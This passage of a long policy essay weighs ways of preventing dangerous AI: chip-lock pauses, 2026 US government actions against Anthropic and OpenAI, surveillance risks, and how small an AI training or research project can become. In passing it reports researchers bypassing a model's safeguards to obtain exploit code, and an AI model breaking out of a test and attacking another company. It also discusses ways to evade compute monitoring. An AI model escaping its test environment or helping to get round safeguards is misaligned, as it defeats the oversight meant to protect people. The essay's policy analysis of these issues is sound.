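| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 | Practically zero |

In Buterin's version, any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI. This makes it hard for a government or company to prevent a pause, since it would have to control all three. But whoever controlled just one could use the threat of a halt as blackmail. Spare keys and a few days' grace would reduce accidental halts, but they would not reduce the risk of blackmail.

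Making the signatures universal removes the most tempting abuse, which is to switch off a rival's chips while keeping one's own running. Aguirre's licensed chips would lack this protection if the issuer could refuse a single owner. Buterin also prefers his scheme to an American race for dominance followed by limits imposed on China. Still, a pause on all chips would affect countries unequally. It would do the most harm where the economy relied most on AI, and it would favour anyone with a secret stock of unmodified chips. Militaries, which worry Buterin most, would have the strongest reason to keep such a stock.

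Much also depends on who the three bodies are, which Buterin doesn't specify. If the same few governments funded and staffed all of them, the bodies might not make independent decisions about whether to sign.

The scheme would also take years to become useful, because existing chips lack the lock. If the world's computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the lock from today, chips without it would still provide an eighth of the total after three years. A shutdown could not reach 90% of computing power until the fourth year, and consumer devices would delay that further. The objection about short timelines therefore applies to the pause as well as to the defences.

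Even a successful shutdown would have gaps. Each signature lasts a week, which could be a long time in a crisis, and an AI skilled at hacking might steal the keys. The remaining 1% to 10% of computing power could run many copies of a finished model. Buterin argues that cutting an escaped AI's resources by a factor of ten to a hundred could still decide whether humans beat it. That seems reasonable, but the defenders would lose most of their own AI at the same time.

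Buterin hopes that the nuisance of going online once a week would discourage governments from extending the lock to personal computers. Most phones and laptops are online all day, so this would be a weak barrier. He also expects that whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later, so the pressure to extend the lock could be strong. He accepts that the pause is only a stopgap, but argues that a year of wartime effort can achieve more than decades of complacent work.

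### How fast, and how open

Supporters of decentralisation disagree about whether to slow AI development. Buterin debated this with Guillaume Verdon, who heads the computing company Extropic and is a leading voice of e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. The venture-capital firm a16z reposted the debate in April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, from a16z crypto, summarises e/acc as pushing progress as quickly as possible, and d/acc as taking more care to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Coinlive reports that Buterin said he did not oppose artificial general intelligence, but thought it would be safer in eight years than in four.

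Whether he is right depends on what limits the defences. If defenders mainly lack better AI, slowing AI delays the defence along with the threat. If they mainly need time to refit buildings, train staff and win public trust, four extra years could help a lot. Buterin said in the debate that more computing power cannot speed up the kinds of progress that involve people. Software probably fits Verdon's side better, since AI can speed up the proofs, while air filtration fits Buterin's.

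Accelerating AI progress may also undermine decentralisation, since a field that starts with many competitors might not keep them. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, a developer with a 10% lead keeps a 10% lead. If growth accelerates as systems improve, the lead widens. For example, if each system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its ability and two developers start at 1.1 and 1, the first reaches 110 by the time the second reaches 10.

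Some people would respond by making sure the right developer wins. The blogger Scott Alexander defends a plan in which safety-minded companies race ahead, pause just before AI becomes too dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. In his November essay, Buterin objects that racing works as well for bad developers as for good ones. He prefers what Alexander once called asymmetric weapons, which are stronger in the hands of good people, and vaccines come fairly close to this ideal.

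Open-weight models are a harder case. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that Buterin wants public access to models, partly so that more people have defensive tools, alongside cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. But publishing a model ends Toner's buffer for whatever that model can do. A school and an attacker could start using it to look for holes in the school's network on the same day. Giving defenders access a few months early would help, but someone would have to decide who counts as a defender. If the list included only large companies and friendly governments, it would recreate the concentration of power that Buterin wants to avoid.

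## The case that the enforcing state becomes the danger

If officials decide who counts as a defender, they also decide who gets the best AI systems. Some critics fear that power more than they fear the systems. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that a would-be world ruler would win power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering to prevent it. Thiel feared that this would produce a one-world state. Douthat pointed out that such a ruler might have a use for the surveillance technology Thiel invests in. Mises Wire's *The Threats of AI Come from the State*, a libertarian essay, attacks Palantir's government work and says that AI experts who worry about "bad actors" overlook the state, which it considers the actor with the worst record.

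These warnings don't explain how an agency that inspects data centres would end up ruling anyone. An online forum exchange in 2023 came closer to an explanation. One writer had told fellow AI safety supporters that nobody was proposing a global surveillance state, because governments could monitor large data centres without disturbing anyone's privacy. A critic replied that the technical design behind this claim was still a list of unsolved problems, and that if developers learned to train models across many scattered machines, the monitoring would extend to those machines too. The critic added that governments might not choose the least invasive method available. And if machines came to do most of the thinking that mattered, the critic argued, a government that decided which machines were legal would control the most important resource on earth.

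The critic accepted that this machinery might still be necessary but wanted its supporters to account for the risk, which seems fair. The writer was right about what people were proposing, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues later drafted leaves home computers alone. But the people who draft a power do not control how later governments use it.

### How enforcement could concentrate power

Function creep, in which data collected for one purpose is used for another, is the most familiar way that enforcement becomes dangerous. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) admits that this carried "real costs" with customers. The purpose is reasonable, but a prosecutor or an immigration agency might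 want the same records for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI.

AI also makes such records much more useful. A week has 168 hours, so watching one person constantly takes more than four full-time workers, and no government can afford that for many people. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that the US National Security Agency (NSA) spent billions of dollars on the mass data collection that its former contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The one success it could point to was catching an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball, who worked on the Snowden stories, argues that the NSA collected more than it could analyse, and that language models remove this limit.

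Exclusive access requires no spying. A government, or partners it chooses, can use a new model while everyone else waits. The value of this head start depends on its length and how fast models improve. If some ability doubles every four months, a 30-day lead gives the holder about 19% more of it than others have, while a one-year lead gives eight times as much. A month would therefore matter little for most purposes. Hacking may be an exception, since a month of sole access to a tool that finds unknown software flaws could be long enough to break into a great many systems.

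The choice of partners matters too. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical White House that secretly gives the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, early access to a new model before an election. Without public rules, this would be hard to notice.

A government could also use its AI systems to stop everyone else from catching up. This third mechanism, lockout, is the most speculative of the three and the hardest to reverse. Voters may still be able to remove a government after function creep, but a government with a large and permanent lead in AI might be able to stop them.

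### Leicht's lockdown

*Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay by the AI policy writer Leicht, explains how the United States might reach that point without anyone intending it. Leicht thinks the security risks are real and that officials have good reasons to act. Modern states disarmed private armies to keep a monopoly on violence, and they will not let everyone carry a cyberweapon.

Governments have often failed to control powerful technologies. The printing press spread because no ruler was strong enough to stop it, and in the 1990s American officials failed to restrict strong encryption. Leicht expects AI to be easier to contain because it depends on expensive data centres and on investors whom a government can frighten. Leicht adds that a government could use the best AI systems to monitor chips, find developers who were catching up, and speed up its own research to widen its lead.

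Leicht divides the process into three stages. At first, officials have no clear legal authority, but companies do what they ask for fear of something worse. Next, the government formalises its early access to models and discourages the use of open-weight ones. Finally, a president uses arms-export law and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry in the national interest, to turn a company into something close to a state body. The government takes each step in response to a genuine scare, so many people who would oppose the final result welcome the steps that lead to it.

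A lockdown by one country would probably not contain dangerous AI. Leicht notes that the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and an American president cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. A worldwide ban would work only if nobody could build dangerous AI beyond its reach, but that same reach would make an abusive lockdown much harder to escape.

### The American measures of 2026

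Leicht wrote that the early game had already begun. The main events that summer were these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI security |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department tells Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdraws both models for everyone |
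| June 26 | OpenAI limits its GPT-5.6 model to a small group at the government's request |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts its controls on the Anthropic models |
| July 9 | OpenAI's date for the general release of GPT-5.6 |
| August | The White House finishes its framework for reviewing models and declines to publish it |

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), supports Leicht's claim that the NSA has become central. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

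Leicht goes too far in describing this as four weeks for the government to decide on a release. The order gives officials no power to make that decision, and one clause states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, but the order only requires the agency to develop the test and make the designations. It does not oblige a developer to hand over an unreleased model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could have gaps if major developers decline to take part. Leicht's prediction, however, is that officials who see a model early will behave cautiously and find something worrying in it. They can delay a release by taking longer over their tests.

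Ten days later, the Commerce Department showed that it didn't need the order. Its letter to Anthropic imposed an export rule barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they were inside the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all users, withdrawing a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

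Leicht attributes the letter to an administration that "did not feel included". Anthropic attributes it to Amazon researchers finding a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says eight other models could write the same demonstration. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but if the claim is true, the ban deprived users of a popular product without denying attackers this ability.

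Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department probably used its power to tell a company privately, by letter, that an export needs a licence. Officials have often sent such letters about chip sales to China that might support weapons of mass destruction. The article calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. If the article has identified the right law, this is function creep in the enforcement power itself, because officials used a tool for blocking particular foreign buyers to remove a model from the American market.

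The controls lasted 18 days. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the letter lifting them relied on promises from Anthropic, including one to work with the government on how it releases future models. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. This is probably the best evidence for Leicht's claim that officials retreat from each intervention but keep part of what they gained.

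The government was gentler with OpenAI. It asked the company to restrict a model before launch, which it had never asked of an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary (Fortune, 2026). When the limits ended, a White House official denied having approved the release, saying OpenAI needed no permission (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). That may well be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight, and few companies would have tested whether the request was optional.

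The Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, says in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order really created an involuntary licensing system. The Center for American Progress, on the left, agrees, although it accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. The secrecy around the finished framework strengthens their case. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not say what was in it or who had seen it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read it, while the administration had largely left out open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says that even the models it covers were unclear.

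These events fall far short of a lockdown. GPT-5.6 reached the public about two weeks late, and OpenAI released a stronger model, Astra, in September. Leicht predicted that no sane developer would again simply release a frontier model. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the later releases disprove his prediction or had private approval.

### A company that refused

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began before any of this and directly concerned surveillance. In January 2026, the Pentagon asked for "unrestricted use" of Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News. Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred the military and its contractors from using its Claude models. In a summary reproduced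 by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a federal appeals court said that Anthropic's refusal led to the designation.

The government's position has some merit. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief, not to a technology company. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military needs certainty about the software its missions depend on. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Leaving the decision to Anthropic would also concentrate power, because voters can replace a president but not the head of a company.

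However, "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit. Ball notes that federal agencies can legally buy data in bulk and use it to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. Under a contract that permits everything lawful, agencies could use an AI system to do this for millions of people, unless Congress changed the law.

The dispute shows that a government may punish a supplier for ruling out surveillance. It also shows that one supplier's refusal achieves little, since OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. But the dispute was about procurement, not preventing dangerous AI, and the demand doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance.

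### Measured effects of surveillance

Several studies measure what surveillance does to people, though none of them examines inspectors in data centres.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for self-censorship by counting monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from the start of 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising until June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents. Views then fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the method, and the trend turned downwards. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same change.

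This is good evidence that some people avoid lawful reading when they think the government may be watching, though other events could explain part of the fall. It applies most to monitoring what people ask AI models. Someone who hesitates to read about car bombs might also hesitate to ask a chatbot about a virus or a protest. A meter that records a data centre's electricity use would give them no reason to hesitate.

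Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied far heavier surveillance in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021). East Germany's Stasi had more than 170,000 unofficial informers in 1989, about one for every hundred people. The number varied by county, partly because some of the Stasi's regional offices recruited more heavily than others. They compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a regional border so that the places would be otherwise similar. After reunification, people from counties with more informers trusted one another and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment.

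The method works only if nothing else important changes at those borders, which is plausible in a country that Berlin ran so centrally. But chip inspectors would not recruit people to report on friends and neighbours, as the Stasi did. The nearest equivalents in AI policy are rewards for employees who inform on colleagues, and regular interviews with researchers. Those might make laboratory staff less willing to discuss risky ideas, including safety problems. They would probably do much less damage than the Stasi did, because the informing would concern one narrow activity and an unhappy researcher could change jobs.

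*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems that already use AI or similar methods, from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It uses procurement notices, audits and investigative reports to trace each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state.

Russia's Sfera is the clearest of these examples of function creep. Moscow introduced it to let passengers pay for metro journeys by facial recognition. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Some former protesters said police arrested them before major holidays, when they were not protesting.

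Sania and colleagues found similar weaknesses in democracies. Flock Safety, an American company, runs number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Police must record why they search its data, but many give reasons too vague to audit. Responsibility is divided among the company, the police, businesses and residents' associations, so it is hard to hold anyone to account. Private enforcement could have the same problem, because spreading surveillance among many parties can leave nobody able to stop it, even though it prevents any one organisation from seeing everything.

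The study covers only selected, known surveillance, policing and information-control systems, so it can't be used to estimate how often such systems go wrong. It leaves the features that might prevent abuse to later research. A system that monitors faces or number plates collects information about people from the start. A register of AI chips mostly doesn't, so it would be less useful to a government for finding protesters, though it might be very useful for shutting down an opposition newspaper's AI tools.

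### Which safeguards have held

Supporters of state prevention have several replies, and some of them have now had a test.

The most ambitious proposal, from Yudkowsky and Soares, is to bind governments as well as companies. This would largely solve the problem of exclusive access to the most powerful systems, if governments could check one another. It would do less to address early access to permitted models, and nothing to stop officials from misusing interview notes or chip records. No government has yet accepted such a limit. The Congressional Research Service reports that American policy moved in the opposite direction in June 2026, when the president issued a memorandum telling security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff.

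Divided authority is less demanding. Leicht wants civilian agencies, Congress and outside experts to share the work with the intelligence services. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests how this might work in the extreme case of a single government project to build human-level AI. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block training of new models. Auditors would examine how the project managed risk, and staff would have a channel for dissent that had to resolve their complaints, not just record them. The project's plans would also cover an attempt by insiders to seize power.

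A board with its own legal powers is much harder to ignore than an advisory one, but a president might choose its members, and a frightened Congress might not defend it. The executive order falls well short of this model. The NSA's director has to consult other officials but makes the designation alone, and a later president can cancel the order. Civilian experts could advise in the Fable dispute but had no power to overrule anyone. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the company's safeguards and found them extremely strong.

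Courts have split over the government's measures against Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin (2026) blocked the wider measures on March 26, only 17 days after the company sued, but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. In August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company, and wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check" (Daily Journal). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different supply-chain law. It held that balancing the risks was up to the president and the secretary.

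The courts limited how far the government could punish Anthropic, but let the government exclude the company from military work over a contract term about surveillance. Courts may be a weaker check on export controls. The main export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. Anthropic complied with the controls and negotiated. Even a judge who moved as fast as Lin would have ruled only shortly before the controls ended.

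Expiry dates force a legislature to reconsider a power it granted in a crisis. Congress passed the Patriot Act weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. One provision, due to expire in 2005, let investigators demand business records. Congress renewed it several times while the NSA secretly used it to collect the phone records of most Americans, a use few legislators had expected. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, after Snowden's leak and a court ruling against the programme, and let the provision lapse in 2020.

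The deadline eventually worked, but fifteen years later than planned, and it depended on an illegal leak. Legislators can't properly judge a secret power when it comes up for renewal. Executive Order 14409 has no expiry date, and a classified test would be difficult to review even if the order had one.

Leicht puts more hope in expertise outside the security services. Once the important facts are classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they understand the problem, and each new task they take on makes that argument more convincing. Private evaluators such as METR could weaken it by doing the work better, which is one reason Leicht supports the FRONTIER Act and its independent audits. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined what went wrong when an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked another company. This kind of outside review has held up so far,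 but it depends on companies and officials giving outsiders access.

The danger remains even with these safeguards, but it would also remain if no new AI laws were passed. In 2026 the government used existing powers over exports and procurement to act against Anthropic, without a ban, a treaty or a new department. This weakens the argument that a licensing law would create executive power where none existed. A statute could reduce that power if it required published reasons, a right of appeal and a time limit. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process of this kind, and the Center for American Progress would add a way for Congress to overrule the president. However, a new law could also add inspectors and licences while leaving the old powers in place.

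### How to tell whether the powers stay confined

Neither side has the evidence to settle this yet. Critics cite surveillance that spread, and supporters cite dangerous industries that governments inspect without oppressing anyone. Both can find plenty of examples because they choose them after seeing how they turned out.

A fairer study would list every inspection or licensing power that certain countries adopted in a given period, and only then check which ones officials used for other purposes. It would need many cases. If the true rate of function creep is r, the chance that n independent powers all keep to their original purposes is (1 − r)^n. If a study found no function creep in ten cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With thirty cases, it could still be nearly 10%. The study should also separate powers over equipment from powers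 over people, since the case for monitoring data centres depends on that difference.

The American measures could provide more direct evidence if the government kept a public log of which models the NSA designated, how long each review took, and which partners got early access and why. Researchers could then check whether companies in dispute with the administration waited longer than others with similar test results. Anthropic and other developers could report how often officials asked for retained user data, and for what kinds of investigation. If nearly all the requests concerned cyberattacks or weapons, and this remained true after a change of president or a major terrorist attack, the fear of function creep would look much weaker. A growing share of requests about immigration, tax or protests would support the critics.

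Lockout would be harder to detect, because a government succeeding at it would control much of the evidence. The best warning sign might be the delay between when officials can use a model and when the public can. A delay that stayed at about a month would be consistent with a security review. If it grew to a year while the stated risks stayed the same, the government would be keeping the technology for itself.

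## How small a dangerous AI project can become

The minimum size of a dangerous AI project determines whether a state can prevent dangerous AI by watching a few buildings or would have to watch a great many people. People who disagree about policy mostly agree that these projects are shrinking, but they differ on whether anyone could stop this. How fast the projects shrink also matters a great deal.

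### What a government could undo

Barnett lists fifteen developments that would make AI harder to restrain, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. The ratings are judgements, not measurements. Eight of the fifteen concern the size of projects or where people can run them:

| Development | What a government would lose | Could it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips spread to places nobody tracks | Knowledge of where training could happen | With difficulty |
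| Chip production spreads to many factories | An easy way to count new chips | With difficulty |
| Operators learn to fool the monitoring | Trust in inspected data centres | Yes |
| Developers can train across many small clusters | The link between big training runs and big buildings | With difficulty |
| Better algorithms reduce the compute needed | The value of any fixed threshold | Almost impossible |
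| A new kind of AI needs far less training compute | Possibly the whole approach | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | The option of watching only training | Almost impossible |
| The model's weights get out | Control over who runs it | Almost impossible |

Governments can buy back or seize chips, but they can't make people forget an algorithm. Barnett rates several political obstacles as reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and governments' refusal to admit inspectors. A government that changed its mind late might therefore face less political difficulty but a technical problem it could no longer reverse.

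The number of chips that inspectors miss matters more than the percentage. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. If inspectors found 99% of them, the remaining 157,000, gathered in one place and running at half speed, could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about two weeks.

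Some chips are already hard to trace. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Governments may also hide chips in military data centres, or stockpile them if they expect a ban. New chips are easier to trace while the supply chain stays concentrated. Barnett would require new chips to work only if their location is verified, and steer small buyers towards renting chips in the cloud. This would keep the hardware where inspectors could find it, but make small developers more dependent on a few large companies.

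### How fast the compute requirement falls

Barnett cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. This means it halves about every seven and a half months at the low end and about every two months at the high end. The range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from MIRI, the institute that drafted the treaty. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. It also measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match a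 score falls once one developer has reached it. Catch-up is the more relevant measure for a small project, which would usually be copying what a large one had already done.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes a score on an index of ten tests, finds each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. It repeats this for a range of scores. The estimated improvement ranges from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, with a weighted average of 57 and a median of 16. Without the one score level that produced the 30,000-fold result, the average falls to about 25. The post forecast a twentyfold improvement for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

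A critic replied that newer models may be tuned to do well on the tests, and that test questions may have leaked into their training data. Reasoning models also use more compute when they run, which may offset part of the reduction in training compute. The critic still agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up.

Other estimates fall in between. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 3.2 for the fall in the cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score, after removing the effect of better hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites published estimates from 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he admits that his guess might change from day to day.

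He suspects that much of the gain comes from better data. One source of such data is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took about 3% as much compute to train. Distillation requires a larger model, so if governments stopped frontier training, catch-up would probably slow down once small models had learnt all they could from the existing large ones.

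Some algorithmic improvements also work much better in large training runs. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues) could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales, or a factor of at most about 1.5 a year. Epoch AI calculates that these results imply a factor of 2.2 a year for runs of 10^23 operations, but this relies on extrapolating from experiments 100,000 times smaller. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) estimates a factor of about 1.6 a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

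This bias towards large runs may not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers who could never get more compute might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. A compute cap would give many more people a reason to look for such methods.

### Sixteen chips against a frontier run

Under the draft treaty, anyone could keep up to sixteen H100s without monitoring. Suppose each chip manages half of its roughly 10^15 operations a second. In a year of about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, the cluster would perform

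16 × 0.5 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 operations.

A training run of 10^26 operations needs 400 times as much compute as the cluster can supply. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the cluster could train a model with the same ability after t years, where g^t = 400, so t = ln 400 / ln g.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Wait before a year-long run on 16 H100s is enough |
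|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 12.7 years |
| 2.2 times | Epoch AI's calculation for runs of 10^23 operations | 7.5 years |
| 3 times | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 5.5 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | MIRI's weighted average | 1.5 years |

Training would then take another year. The calculation also assumes that progress continues at a steady rate, that it helps small runs as much as large ones, and that the group can get the new algorithms and data. A ban on research would be meant to make those assumptions false. But a group that waited would need less money. If computing per dollar improved by 30% a year, a cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $120,000 five and a half years later.

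The target could also be higher. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Matching that run would add about a year and a half to the wait at the threefold rate, but less than five months at the sixtyfold rate.

The table shows when a small group could reproduce roughly today's abilities, which is not necessarily when it could build something dangerous. If today's best models are already dangerous, as the sponsors of the American bill believe, watching large buildings might be enough for only a couple of years. If danger begins with models that take a thousand times as much training, that period would be more than six years longer at the threefold rate.

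### Training across many small clusters

A determined group could also train a model across several small clusters. Normally, the chips in a training run exchange updates after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years. A 2023 method called DiLoCo avoids most of this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. The resulting model is only slightly worse than one trained the ordinary way.

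By the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousand times less than frontier runs. But their compute had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would close in five to six years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because decentralised projects would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

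Two training runs from 2026 show little sign of twentyfold growth. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens in a run that anyone could join. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which is within the range already reached in 2025. *Agora* (2026) describes another open run, which took 40 days in May and June and used 3.1 × 10^22 operations. Eighteen H100s running at half speed could have done the same work in the same 40 days.

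Spreading a training run over more sites makes it less efficient. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI extrapolates this to a sixfold loss with 10,000 sites. By the same extrapolation, six clusters of sixteen H100s could do the equivalent of a 10^24-operation run in a year. They would cost about $3 million at 2025 prices, which would put a run of the size the draft treaty prohibits within reach of a small company. Doing the equivalent of 10^26 operations in a year would take about 1,700 clusters and $850 million, and a project with that many sites would be hard to keep secret.

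Scattered training is therefore a much more immediate threat to enforcing a very low threshold than to controlling frontier AI. Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or lowering the number of chips it may contain.

### Research on eight chips

A ban on large training runs would stay effective longer if it also slowed the search for better algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computing resources used to develop each of 36 innovations in two leading open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek. Researchers could have developed about half of them on eight H100s or fewer.

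The most famous is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its inventors used a machine with less than a tenth the capacity of one H100. A single H100 at half speed could repeat all the training runs in their paper in under a day.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable", because no known method could reliably find every such cluster. Scher hopes the law itself would deter much of the restricted research, and guesses that making it a crime would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls that figure speculative. A drop that large seems plausible for companies and universities, which depend on investors and public funding, but less so for a secret government project.

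The finding about eight chips probably understates how many chips research takes. Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each idea, which leaves out many failures and much of the later work that showed the ideas were worth using in large models. The compute used for innovations that needed new training experiments has also grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If current trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide.

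Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but more was needed to show how large its advantage was. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a modern version was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at one very small scale, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much compute. A secret lab with eight chips might therefore invent something equally important without realising its importance.

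Automating AI research could reduce the number of people a dangerous project needs. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 models worked autonomously to train a small language model more efficiently. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap to the human record. If AI systems could do all of frontier research, interviewing human researchers would reveal much less about a project. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the extreme case, recursive self-improvement so fast that limits on hardware stop mattering. The main reason to doubt this could happen is that AI researchers, however numerous, would have to share a fixed number of chips for their experiments.

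### After someone has trained the model

A small group may not need to train a model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open-weight model that would run on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best model's score on a common index rose from 10 to 47 in two years.

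Open-weight models of any size, including those that need a small cluster, have been closer to the frontier. Epoch AI put their average lag at four months in the first part of 2026. Its *Open-weight models* put the lag for hacking at 6 to 7 months in October. That month Epoch AI also reported that one of these models, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. If these lags continue, a hacking ability that first appears at a frontier lab in January could be available to anyone with a small cluster by August.

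Running a model is much harder for inspectors to notice than training one because it takes so few chips. Sokhansanj (2025), in *AI Goes Off the Grid*, points out that people who run a model on their own computers can work offline and remove its safeguards. Barnett says that to control this, authorities would have to look for forbidden uses on each chip or check that it ran only approved models. They would have to do this on every cluster large enough to hold a dangerous model.

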